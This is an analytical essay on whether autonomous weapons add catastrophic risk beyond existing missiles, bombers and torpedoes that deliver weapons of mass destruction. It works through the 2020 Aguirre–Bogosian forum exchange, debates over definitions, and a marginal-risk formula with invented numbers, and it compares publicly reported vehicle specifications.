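# Do autonomous weapons add catastrophic risk beyond existing ways of delivering weapons of mass destruction?

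## The dispute and the terms it needs

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A weapon of mass destruction (WMD) ordinarily means a nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapon. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns those that use bullets and ordinary explosives. People disagree about whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, and about who is responsible for its mistakes. A smaller debate, mostly among people who study global catastrophes, concerns what happens if an autonomous weapon carries a nuclear warhead, a chemical agent or a pathogen. Some writers consider this a new danger. Sceptics answer that militaries have had missiles, bombers and torpedoes to deliver WMD for decades, and that one more delivery vehicle changes little.

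### The 2020 exchange

Both positions appeared on a single web page in November 2020. Anthony Aguirre posted *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and effort. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. He suspected that many of the forum's readers thought autonomous weapons unimportant, and he gave three reasons to think otherwise. First, an agreement on such weapons would be practice for governing far more capable AI. Second, swarms of small anti-personnel drones could cheaply kill on the scale of existing WMD. Third, autonomous weapons of all kinds could make wars, including nuclear war, more likely to start or escalate.

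That main case does not include drones that carry WMD. Aguirre discussed them in one sentence of the twelfth footnote, writing that miniature autonomous weapons "could efficiently deliver a tiny chemical, biological or radiological payload", which would combine the lethality of existing WMD with the precision of autonomous weapons. The footnote does not mention nuclear warheads, presumably because none would fit on a miniature drone. In another footnote, Aguirre imagined gnat-sized drones carrying a poison or a non-contagious biological agent, but only to show how loose the physical limits are, and added that speculating about particular technologies is probably not worthwhile.

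Kyle Bogosian (kbog on the forum), who had already written longer sceptical posts on the subject, replied to the essay point by point. He responded to the footnote that the ability to deploy WMD does not make drones "anything special", because one could also combine chemical, biological or nuclear weapons with tactical ballistic missiles, hypersonic vehicles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound), torpedoes or bombers.

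Aguirre's long reply to Bogosian's comments covers treaties, terrorist use of swarms and the threshold for going to war, but not this point about payloads. The exchange on payloads therefore consists of one sentence from each writer, and neither gave evidence for his claim.

### The objection as an argument

Bogosian's sentence leaves most of its reasoning unstated. Spelled out, it goes like this:

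1. The payload does the harm.
2. Existing vehicles already deliver that payload.
3. A new vehicle therefore adds little.

The payload does nearly all the harm in a nuclear attack, because a warhead destroys the same area whether a missile or a bomber delivers it. With a chemical agent, the toll also depends heavily on how the agent reaches people. With a contagious pathogen, infected people cause most of the spread after the first cases. The relevant evidence is the history of chemical and biological attacks and weapons programmes, particularly where they failed and whether delivery was the reason. A swarm armed with ordinary explosives has no special payload, and the number of vehicles determines how many people it can kill.

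The premise that existing vehicles can already deliver the payload depends on who the attacker is. Everything on Bogosian's list belongs to the armed forces of states. The premise looks safe for a government with a missile force, and evidence of how well its missiles, bombers and torpedoes perform against modern defences can confirm or weaken it. The list is irrelevant to a poor state or a terrorist group, for which the question is whether drones provide something it could not otherwise get.

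Bogosian partly answered this elsewhere in the same comment. He noted that the idea of putting toxins or a dirty bomb (a device that scatters radioactive material) in a shipping container is old, and that no one has carried it out. If attackers had a crude delivery method all along and never used it, the lack of a better one was probably not what held them back. This argument is stronger than the list of missiles, but it is not conclusive. Difficulty in getting the payload or fear of discovery would also explain why no one has done this, and a drone might reduce the fear but not the difficulty. Aguirre argued that autonomous weapons are harder to trace to their owners and less risky to use. Bogosian asked in return whether there had been any unclaimed drone attacks so far, and whether autonomy would change that.

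The conclusion that autonomous weapons add little risk also assumes that delivery vehicles differ only in whether the payload arrives. They may also differ in how readily someone uses them, whether a human can call them back, and what an opponent does on detecting them. A comparison of what the warhead does on arrival would miss these differences. Aguirre's essay addresses the first. He argues that an attacker who can spare children and the wounded, or hit only one kind of person, will feel fewer qualms about killing on a large scale. Bogosian doubted this because he thinks states go to war over national interests, and that the history of armed conflict does not show them much more willing to fight when their weapons become more precise. Aguirre then conceded that precision was not his main reason for expecting wider conflict, and put more weight on the low risk and cost to the user. For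 nuclear forces, the relevant evidence is how long a vehicle stays out of human reach after launch and how autonomous systems change governments' calculations in a crisis.

### Payload, vehicle and three kinds of autonomy

The objection rests on a distinction between the payload, which does the harm, and the delivery system, which carries it to the target. The US military's dictionary of terms, quoted in Franklin (2019), *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, limits WMD to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that can cause large-scale destruction or mass casualties, "excluding the means of transporting or propelling the weapon". Under that definition, neither a bomber nor a drone is a WMD, whatever it carries. But the exclusion applies only where the means of transport is a separable part of the weapon, so a tiny machine built around its payload, like those in Aguirre's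 footnotes, would be a borderline case.

"Autonomous" describes the vehicle, and people use the word for at least three abilities: steering itself to a place, choosing what to strike, and deciding whether and when to launch. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats autonomy for mobility and autonomy for targeting as separate functions. It advises diplomats to discuss autonomy in weapon systems instead of autonomous weapons as one general category. Other writers group the abilities together. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020), an essay by a consultant who specialises in drone swarms and WMD, uses "fully autonomous" to mean self-mobile and self-targeting, with no mention of the decision to launch.

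Homing torpedoes have steered themselves since the Second World War. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke (2022), in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, cite the acoustic kind, which follows sound, as an early "fire and forget" weapon. The crew decides whether to fire and at which ship, and the torpedo then guides itself towards the noise. Whether it chooses its target depends partly on how "choose" is defined, because in a crowded sea it may follow a different ship from the one the crew intended.

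A cruise missile is a cleaner case. It can fly hundreds of kilometres and correct its own course all the way, yet in the standard version people load the position of the target before launch. It steers itself and chooses nothing. (Some anti-ship missiles search for a vessel at the end of their flight, and these sit closer to the torpedo.)

The loitering drone selects its own target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, discusses an Israeli example, the Harpy, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Operators can launch a Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the drone breaks off. People still do much of the choosing, because they decide that active hostile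 radars are lawful targets, compile the library, and set how close a match the weapon needs. But they don't pick the particular radar that the drone hits.

None of these three weapons launches without a human decision. Among weapons in service, the closest to doing so is the rapid-fire gun that protects a warship from incoming missiles. The crew switches it on and supervises it, but it can then fire without a further order because a human could not react in time. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most existing weapons able to acquire and engage targets on their own were defensive systems of this sort, and that loitering weapons were the only offensive type they knew of.

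Bogosian's objection is strongest if "autonomous delivery" means only that a vehicle steers itself. Homing torpedoes and cruise missiles have done this for decades, so his list is a fair reply. The objection is weaker if the term means that a weapon chooses its targets. The precision mentioned in Aguirre's footnote depends on target choice, since a ballistic missile cannot look for particular people. But target choice matters much less for a warhead that destroys a city, because somebody has already picked the city. Autonomous launch decisions raise a different problem, which is grave for nuclear weapons because a mistaken launch may start a war that no government chose. Comparing vehicles by what they can carry does not address this problem.

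Diplomats have mostly agreed to define an autonomous weapon as one that chooses its targets. A UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December of that year, describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a person set the target's parameters in advance, so the definition seems to cover the Harpy.

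The group has argued over the verbs. It dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, and it also debated whether a weapon must perform all the functions or any one of them. Sari would drop the word again, arguing that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the characterisation in the later draft report workable and urged states not to narrow it. On 4 September 2026 the group finished its work with a consensus on the basic elements of a definition, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). That November the convention's 128 member states agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).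 They have not yet decided whether it will be legally binding.

The December draft's characterisation of autonomous weapons does not mention payload. Sari observes that target selection separates an autonomous weapon from one that merely delivers force against a target a human chose in advance. So an uncrewed vehicle could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, steering itself for days, and not count as an autonomous weapon, provided that people had fixed its destination. According to a UN transcript, Turkey made a related point when it joined the consensus, saying it understood that one of the report's safeguards does not rule out autonomous navigation within mission parameters a human has already authorised. Any instrument built on this definition may therefore not cover some of the cases that matter most for catastrophic risk.

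### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

The United Nations settled its definition of weapons of mass destruction between 1946 and 1948. The definition covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons "which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons named. The argument over drone swarms is largely about that last clause.

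Kallenborn thinks armed, fully autonomous swarms plausibly count as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), because a swarm can grow past any threshold of mass harm and its members cannot adequately tell civilian from military targets. Aguirre also calls some anti-personnel autonomous weapons WMD, but his test is whether one person, acting through the weapon, can directly cause many deaths without much support, such as an army to command. He rejects indiscriminateness as a criterion because a biological weapon that attacked only some people would surely still be a WMD. He also expects autonomous weapons to discriminate among targets much better than other WMD do, and thinks this makes their use more likely. The two writers apply the same label for nearly opposite reasons, so their agreement on it is poor evidence that they agree about the danger.

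Governments also stretch the term. In December 2025 the White House announced an order designating the opioid fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction (Beck, 2025, *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction*). According to the order, illicit fentanyl is closer to a chemical weapon than to a narcotic. The traditional list includes radiological weapons, but Kallenborn points out that they pose little risk of prompt harm and would be better described as weapons of mass disruption.

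The label still has consequences, which is why Kallenborn defends it. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states can place WMD and don't define the term narrowly, so a swarm that counted as a WMD could not lawfully be stationed in orbit or on the sea floor. The category also affects public opinion. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 percent of respondents favoured military intervention in Syria, but 63 percent favoured it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on civilians.

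A narrow definition of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), covering only nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, works best for comparing delivery systems. If the definition included swarms, the claim that autonomous weapons add a new means of mass destruction would be true regardless of the evidence. Swarms with ordinary explosives may still kill a great many people, so we need to estimate how many they could kill, whether or not they count as WMD.

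### What counts as a global catastrophe

Mass destruction and global catastrophe are events of different sizes. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least one million people, within minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world. The deaths may come from one event or from a series of directly connected events, so all the deaths in a war that grows out of a single strike count together. Under an early and influential definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, a disaster with 10,000 deaths might not qualify, while one with 10 million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses would. The million-death threshold falls between those two death tolls, and Maas and colleagues grant that any such threshold is contestable. They needed one because, unlike dangers that would plainly kill hundreds of millions, military AI could lead to disasters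 with projected deaths in the hundreds of thousands or low millions, where it is unclear whether the term applies.

The threshold for a global catastrophe is high enough that mass-casualty attacks can fall far below it. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki killed between 39,000 and somewhat more than 50,000 people, according to figures Kallenborn gives. Aguirre cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton warhead on the centre of San Francisco would kill 200,000 people, a fifth of the threshold and all in one region. Kallenborn's provisional baseline for a swarm that counts as a WMD is 1,000 armed drones. If each drone killed one person, the toll would be a thousandth of the threshold.

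To cause a global catastrophe, an attacker would generally need many warheads, an agent that spreads from person to person, or a first strike that sets off a much larger war. Aguirre's footnote describes a precise drone with a tiny payload, which meets none of these conditions on its own. Precision limits who dies, and an agent that does not spread kills only the people it reaches. Unless used in enormous numbers, such a weapon could contribute to a global catastrophe only by provoking a much larger war.

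## How to compare the risk from different delivery systems

The marginal risk of a new delivery system is the risk with it minus the risk without it, given every alternative the attacker still has. A drone that can carry a nerve agent therefore adds to the danger of chemical attack only if somebody would use it that way and could not have done as much harm by other means. Bogosian accepts that drones could deliver WMD, but objects that the marginal risk is small.

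Warnings about new weapons tend to describe what the weapon could do, as US officials' warnings about Iraqi drones did before the 2003 invasion. But the risk also depends on who has a payload, whether they want to use it, and what they would do without the weapon.

Researchers have had much the same argument about AI models. Earlier work had shown that models anyone can download and run could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the same information was already on the public internet, so the demonstration did not show any added risk. They argued that a full analysis would identify the attacker, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of what the model adds, ask how defences would adapt, and state its assumptions. Six of the seven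 studies they checked were incomplete by this standard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

Comparing a new technology with existing tools can show that it adds considerable risk, even when those tools could already do the same kind of harm. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people. People could already make these with Photoshop, but open models made it much easier for those without the skill. Bogosian's list of missiles and bombers therefore does not settle whether autonomous weapons add risk.

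Weapons analysts had used a similar method years before. *Evaluating novel threats to the homeland* (Jackson, 2008), a study for the research institute RAND, compared cruise missiles and drones with vest bombs, car bombs and mortars from the point of view of an attacker choosing among them. RAND calls this a "red analysis of alternatives", because red is the usual colour for the enemy in war games. According to SpaceNews, the study found that drones and cruise missiles appealed mainly because they could evade defences and strike several places at once, but that their cost would push most adversaries towards something cheaper. It classed them as a "niche threat". The method is still useful, but that conclusion is less reliable now because drones have become far cheaper since 2008.

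### The formula

For each actor that might attack, the comparison needs three numbers:

expected deaths per year = w × s × h

For each actor, w is the chance in a given year that it has a payload and decides to attack, s is the chance that its best available vehicle gets the payload through, and h is the number of deaths if it does. The total risk is the sum of w × s × h over all actors. The marginal risk of a new vehicle is the change in that total when the vehicle becomes available.

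Similar formulas are common. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reviewed more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk, and found that the literature mostly treats it as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which correspond roughly to w, s and h. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed version for AI misuse. It estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of the attack works, and the damage from a successful attack. It also estimates the risk without AI before estimating what AI adds. The paper criticizes safety rules based only on what a model can do, because they leave out how attackers behave and how harm would come about.

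Because s is defined by a state's best delivery system, a drone that gets through five times in ten leaves s at 0.9 if the state's missiles already get through nine times in ten. The drone could still add risk by raising w or h. A government might be readier to use a vehicle that is cheap or hard to trace, which would raise w, or the drone might spread a chemical agent more effectively, which would raise h. A sceptic therefore has to address w and h as well as s.

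### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. In this example, a new delivery vehicle becomes available to three kinds of attacker and improves each one's chance of getting a payload to its target.

| Attacker | w | s before | s after | h | Expected deaths a year before | After | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major power | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 50,000,000 | 45,000 | 45,500 | 500 |
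| Small state | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 100,000 | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| Armed group | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The proportional increase is largest for the armed group. The deaths it is expected to cause triple, while those caused by the small state rise by half and those caused by the major power rise by about 1 percent. In absolute terms the order is reversed, and the major power accounts for over nine-tenths of the added deaths. The absolute figures are the better guide for saving lives. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by noting that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

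Besides expected deaths, another reasonable measure is the yearly chance of a successful attack, which rises by one in 100,000 for the major power, one in 5,000 for the armed group and one in 2,500 for the small state. Officials preparing a city's hospitals would reasonably care more about the small state and the armed group. But neither one's attack would kill close to a million people, so neither adds to the chance of a global catastrophe unless its attack sets off a larger war.

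If the major power instead keeps its old vehicle, with s = 0.90, but its leaders become 10 percent more likely to attack, w rises from 0.001 to 0.0011. Expected deaths then rise by 0.0001 × 0.90 × 50,000,000, or 4,500 a year, which is nine times the 500 added by the better vehicle. A rise in w of only about 1.1 percent would add 500 expected deaths a year.

This is because s cannot exceed 1. An attacker that already succeeds nine times in ten can gain little from better delivery, and even a perfect vehicle would add only 5,000 expected deaths a year in this example. Willingness to attack starts at one in a thousand and could increase many times over. So for an attacker with good missiles, whether a new vehicle makes leaders more willing to attack matters more than whether it penetrates defences better.

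Invented numbers cannot show whether autonomous weapons have such an effect. Aguirre made the argument with real-world estimates. He put the deaths from a large nuclear war at between 1 and 7 billion in the first year, and cited estimates of between 0.5 and 20 percent for the chance of such a war over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, the expected number of additional deaths would be between about 500,000 and 150 million. He then considered a war in which machines replace human soldiers, tens of thousands of whom would otherwise die. If the machines save 50,000 soldiers, and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, then an increase of one in 20,000 in the chance of escalation to nuclear war would add as many expected deaths as the machines prevent.

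Bogosian objected that Aguirre's range was too wide, because multiplying the two low estimates together, or the two high ones, gives an implausibly extreme result. He took 4 billion deaths and a 10 percent chance of nuclear war as middle values, and calculated that a one-tenth rise in that chance would add 40 million expected deaths. Against this he set the lives that automation might save. At the time 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and he estimated that cutting that by a quarter would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He conceded that a one-tenth rise in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh this benefit, but thought a tenth too pessimistic. On his own middle values, however, a rise from 10 percent to about 10.02 percent would be enough to cancel it. The disagreement depends on how much autonomy changes the chance of war, and neither writer had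 a measurement of that.

### Three ways to be distinctive

People who call autonomous weapons a new kind of danger may mean that the weapons can kill more people than existing ones, that they make an attack or its success more likely, or that they enable new attackers. Each claim needs its own evidence. In the formula, the first claim means a larger h, and the second means a larger w or s. The third means that w or s rises from almost zero for some actors.

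A new delivery vehicle rarely raises the maximum harm an attack could do, because that depends mostly on the payload. Chemical agents are the main exception. In *Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1991), Fetter isolated the payload's effect by comparing different warheads on the same missile. Maas and colleagues reason similarly that giving each drone in a swarm a deadlier weapon could raise the toll, but the supply of those weapons, not of drones, would then limit the attack. They also expect militaries to see swarms as a complement to their existing deterrents, since a swarm is unlikely to be as destructive as modern thermonuclear weapons.

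Claims that autonomous weapons make war more likely do not depend on what the weapons carry. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier". It cites faster decisions, accidents in complicated systems, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. All of these could make a war between great powers more likely, so they affect the risk through w. A comparison of drones and missiles as carriers of warheads would leave them out.

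New attackers produce the largest proportional increases in risk because they start from almost zero, but the absolute increase can still be tiny. In the invented example, 2,500 armed groups would have to gain the new vehicle to add the same 500 expected deaths a year as the major power. If the armed group instead had a contagious agent that would kill ten million people, the same improvement in s would add 2,000 expected deaths a year, four times the major power's figure. But a better vehicle might barely improve s for such an agent, because it spreads from person to person. New attackers are most worrying when their payload is very deadly and difficulty delivering it is what stops them, and it is uncertain how often both are true.

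*Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009) proposes a test for novel threats. Planners first check whether existing security efforts can cover the threat. If they can, it is a niche threat and needs no programme of its own. Threats that are too unusual, too likely or too harmful for existing efforts to cover should be ranked by how easily an attacker could carry them out. This ranking makes sense for terrorist attacks of roughly similar size, but it would be a poor guide for comparing attacks whose death tolls range from a thousand to fifty million.

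### Errors of comparison

A comparison should use delivery systems from the same year. Aguirre's estimate of $100 for a small armed drone assumes near-future technology and mass production. Maas and colleagues compare the resulting cost of an attack, $40 million for 100,000 deaths, with published prices for existing nuclear weapons, such as $33.5 million for a Minuteman III missile, excluding warheads. By the time anyone can build the drone at that price, the missile may have changed too, and better guidance or computing would improve both. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. Bogosian judged the threat from swarms partly by the $100 drones on sale in 2020, but consumer products from that year are weak evidence of what a military could build ten years later.

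Updating the baseline with every new product causes a different problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk grows unnoticed because each developer measures only the latest increase. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise advises against comparing each freely downloadable model only with its predecessor. The same could happen with weapons. Suppose the small state in the example acquires four new drones in succession, and each raises s by 0.05. Each adds 10 expected deaths a year, which may look too small to matter, but together they add 40. A state can compare a drone with its predecessor when deciding whether to buy it, but judging whether drones as a class have added risk requires a baseline without any of them.

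Defences also change, and s depends on them. Bogosian argued that small drones could not kill as many civilians as Aguirre feared, partly because people would shelter indoors and cities could install anti-drone systems. Aguirre replied that this assumed little progress in the weapons and a willingness to protect every soft target. Bogosian answered that anyone who imagines better attacks should imagine better defences as well. He is right, but this does not show that defences will keep pace or be affordable. According to SpaceNews, the 2008 RAND study found that active defences against drones and cruise missiles were too expensive to run and could protect only very small areas. It recommended spending on preventing attacks instead. Aguirre also noted that countermeasures have costs even when they work. The formula counts only deaths, so it leaves out any spending needed to keep s low.

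A comparison of worst cases considers h but leaves out w and s. Worst cases attract attention because they are easy to picture. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, a critique of US spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001, found that officials concentrated on worst-case scenarios, exaggerated terrorists' abilities, and added probabilities they should have multiplied. With the new vehicle, the armed group in the example has a one in a thousand chance of attacking in a given year and a three in ten chance of success if it does. Multiplying these gives a three in ten thousand chance of a successful attack that year, while adding them would give about three in ten.

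An analyst can also easily overstate the added risk by attributing to a new vehicle every death in an attack that uses it, including deaths the attacker would have caused with another delivery system. For the major power, this method gives 45,500 expected deaths a year, although the vehicle adds only 500. For the armed group, it gives 0.3 instead of 0.2. Bogosian's objection is right that the error is largest where the attacker's alternatives are best.

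The alternatives can be simpler than the ones he listed. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), US intelligence agencies in the early 2000s thought a WMD attack on the United States was more likely to come by ship, truck or aeroplane than by intercontinental missile. An armed group without missiles may still be able to use a truck. Maas and colleagues make a similar point about attacks on power plants, shipping canals and other critical infrastructure, which might cause wide disruption but do not seem to need autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons have to be compared with what the particular attacker could otherwise use, and with how well that would work.

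### Where the formula breaks down

History puts only loose limits on w. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their frequency. The last nuclear attack was 81 years ago, in 1945. If the yearly chance has been constant since then, it could be anything up to about 3.6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The major power's w in the example was 0.1 percent. Both values are compatible with the record, although the higher one implies 36 times as many expected deaths.

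Some rankings hold even when w is very uncertain. If each attacker's w could be anywhere from a tenth of its value in the example to ten times that value, the better vehicle would add between 50 and 5,000 expected deaths a year through the major power, between 4 and 400 through the small state, and between 0.02 and 2 through the armed group. The major power stays ahead of the armed group throughout these ranges, but the small state might overtake the major power. Murray and colleagues handle such ranges by asking experts for a most likely value and an interval, then running many simulated draws to get a spread of results. This shows uncertainty that a single figure leaves out, but it still depends on the experts' intervals being wide enough.

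The formula also gives the wrong answer if its inputs are averages of factors that rise and fall together. Suppose that in calm years the major power's w is 0.0002 and an attack would kill 10 million people, while in tense years w is 0.0018 and an attack would kill 90 million. If half of all years are tense, the averages are 0.001 and 50 million, as in the table, and the formula gives 45,000 expected deaths a year. Calculating each kind of year separately and then averaging gives 73,800. Separate calculations for peace and crisis therefore remove some of the problem, but not all of it. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised multiplying factors in this way to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure.

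In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that terrorism differs from earthquakes and engineering failures because attackers respond to what they learn. An attacker who knows which attacks the defender thinks most likely may avoid them, making the estimate wrong. An attacker who is unsure what will work may instead choose the attack the defender ranks as most likely. A patient attacker may wait until the odds are good, which makes w depend on s. Suppose the small state attacks only when it rates its chance of success as better than even. It never attacks with its old vehicle, at 0.40, but with the new one, at 0.60, it attacks with the yearly chance in the table. The new vehicle then adds 120 expected deaths a year, three times the original answer.

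The rule about the best available vehicle can also fail when the attacker is able to find out beforehand which vehicles will work. Suppose the small state still has a vehicle that works 40 percent of the time, and acquires one that works only 30 percent of the time. Under the formula, the second vehicle adds nothing. But if the two fail for unrelated reasons and the state can learn in advance which will work, its chance of having at least one that works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58 percent, and the second vehicle adds 36 expected deaths a year. If the same radar would stop both, it adds almost none. So a vehicle that is worse than a missile on average can still add risk if it gets past the defences that stop the missile. Bogosian's argument from existing vehicles does not address this case.

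Brown and Cox show what this means for a defender with a limited budget. In their example, one attack has a 60 percent chance of success and another has a 30 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which would save 900,000 of those lives, or more lightly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever attack came. Heavy protection against the attack more likely to succeed is best if the attacker has only those odds to go on. But if he can learn in advance that this attack will fail, he switches to the other, and lighter protection against both saves more lives on average (576,000, compared with 540,000). When the defender does not know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend considering the whole range of plausible probabilities and choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case expected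 loss.

One attack can also lead to another, so h should include any wider war that follows. In the original example, if one in every hundred successful attacks by the small state drew in a major power and led to 50 million further deaths, the average toll would rise from 100,000 to 600,000. The new vehicle would then add 240 expected deaths a year instead of 40. Most of that added risk would come from escalation, and would depend as much on the small state's location and allies as on the vehicle.

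Finally, opponents react before anyone attacks. If one state fields a vehicle that threatens another's nuclear forces, the other may put its missiles on higher alert, and its w may rise even though it has gained no new weapon. A vehicle can also lower w, because a state confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to launch early in a crisis. The marginal risk of a vehicle can therefore be negative, even if the vehicle makes every attack more likely to succeed. In the example, a fall of 2 percent in the major power's w would prevent about 900 expected deaths a year, more than the 540 that better delivery added across all three attackers.

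## What existing missiles, bombers and torpedoes already do

In the invented example, the major power's existing vehicle delivered its payload nine times in ten. Real missiles can do about as well. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, analysed Ukrainian air force reports of Russian attacks between September 2022 and December 2024. It found that 89.9 percent of Russia's Iskander-M ballistic missiles and 94.6 percent of its Kh-22 cruise missiles reached their targets, compared with about 10 percent of its Shahed drones, which are cheap propeller-driven aircraft that steer themselves to a target and explode there.

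The Shahed carries ordinary explosives, but it is the closest weapon in mass use to an autonomous delivery system. On these figures, a state that owned all three weapons would be less likely to succeed if it moved a payload from a missile to a drone.

### The vehicles on the list

Bogosian's list leaves out cruise missiles, which are the closest relatives of a long-range drone.

A ballistic missile's engines burn for a few minutes, and then the warhead coasts, usually through space, and falls on its target. A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that stays low for most of its flight. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, like a ballistic warhead, but it descends early into the upper atmosphere and glides the rest of the way, and it can turn as it glides. A bomber carries far more than any of these, can return to base to reload, and can turn back before it attacks.

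| Vehicle | Speed | Range | Payload | Getting past defences | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile (Minuteman III, US) | 24,000 km/h when the engines stop | Over 9,600 km | One nuclear warhead, formerly three | Few defences can reach it, and decoys can confuse those | About $7 million, in old dollars |
| Cruise missile (Tomahawk, US) | 880 km/h | About 1,300 km | Under 500 kg | Flies very low on an evasive route, but defenders can shoot it down | $3.64 million (2026 dollars) |
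| Hypersonic glide vehicle (Avangard, Russia) | Reportedly Mach 20 or more | Intercontinental | One nuclear warhead | Glides beneath long-range interceptors and can change course | No public price; about $60 million each for shorter-range US gliders, with 20 years' upkeep |
| Bomber (B-52H, US) | 1,050 km/h | About 14,200 km | About 31,500 kg | Can release cruise missiles from a distance | $84 million (2012 dollars) |
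| Torpedo (Mark 48, US) | 52 km/h | 8 km officially, perhaps 50 km | 295 kg of high explosive | Resists decoys and can attack again after a miss | About $5 million |

The prices are only a rough guide. The $7 million for the Minuteman III comes from Atomic Archive's *LGM-30 Minuteman III ICBM*, but Maas and colleagues used $33.5 million. The missile's speed and range come from the U.S. Air Force's *LGM-30G Minuteman III*, which gives no price. The current Tomahawk's price comes from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation procurement command, and its speed from Naval Technology. Its range and payload are those Fetter gave for the 1991 version. The B-52H figures come from Air Force Global Strike Command (2025). That bomber is long out of production, and a new B-21 stealth bomber costs $692 million on average in 2022 dollars, according to the U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider*. The Air Force wants the B-21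 to be able to fly with or without a crew, so a nuclear-capable bomber may become a drone.

Avangard's reported speed comes from Wright and Tracy's *Hypersonic Weapons*. The $60 million average comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, which estimated that buying 300 intermediate-range gliders and maintaining them for 20 years would cost $17.9 billion in 2023 dollars. These American weapons would not carry nuclear warheads.

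The torpedo is the weakest example on the list. The Royal Australian Navy's *Mark 48* gives its range as 8 km, while The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy's Mark 48 Heavy Torpedo Is Unstoppable* gives up to 31 miles (50 km) at lower speeds. Even the longer range would not threaten most cities, and the U.S. Navy lists only a high-explosive warhead. Bogosian's point about torpedoes applies only to nuclear-armed ones, such as Russia's intercontinental Poseidon.

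The rest of the list has long been available to states. In *Nuclear, Biological, and Chemical Weapons and Missiles*, a survey for the US Congress, Shuey (2001) found that every country with a reported offensive biological programme already had aircraft, artillery and missiles. All but three of the countries that had reportedly held or sought chemical weapons had missiles as well as other means of delivery. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all had aircraft that could carry a nuclear weapon. Very few of these states lacked a delivery vehicle, although these findings don't show that each state could use its vehicles effectively with each payload.

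### How much the payload matters, and how much the vehicle

Fetter wrote his 1991 study a few months after Iraq fired about 80 modified Scud missiles at cities in Israel and Saudi Arabia. At the time, some 25 countries had ballistic missiles or were trying to get them. Armies had used guided ballistic missiles extensively in only four wars, always with high explosive. Fetter wanted to know how much worse other warheads would be.

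Fetter compared how many people different warheads would kill if the same missile, with a one-tonne payload, hit a large, sparsely populated city. High explosive would kill about 5 people, and a Hiroshima-sized nuclear warhead about 40,000. With effective civil defence, the figures would fall to about 2 and 20,000. The nuclear warhead is therefore 8,000 to 10,000 times deadlier, which Fetter rounded to 10,000.

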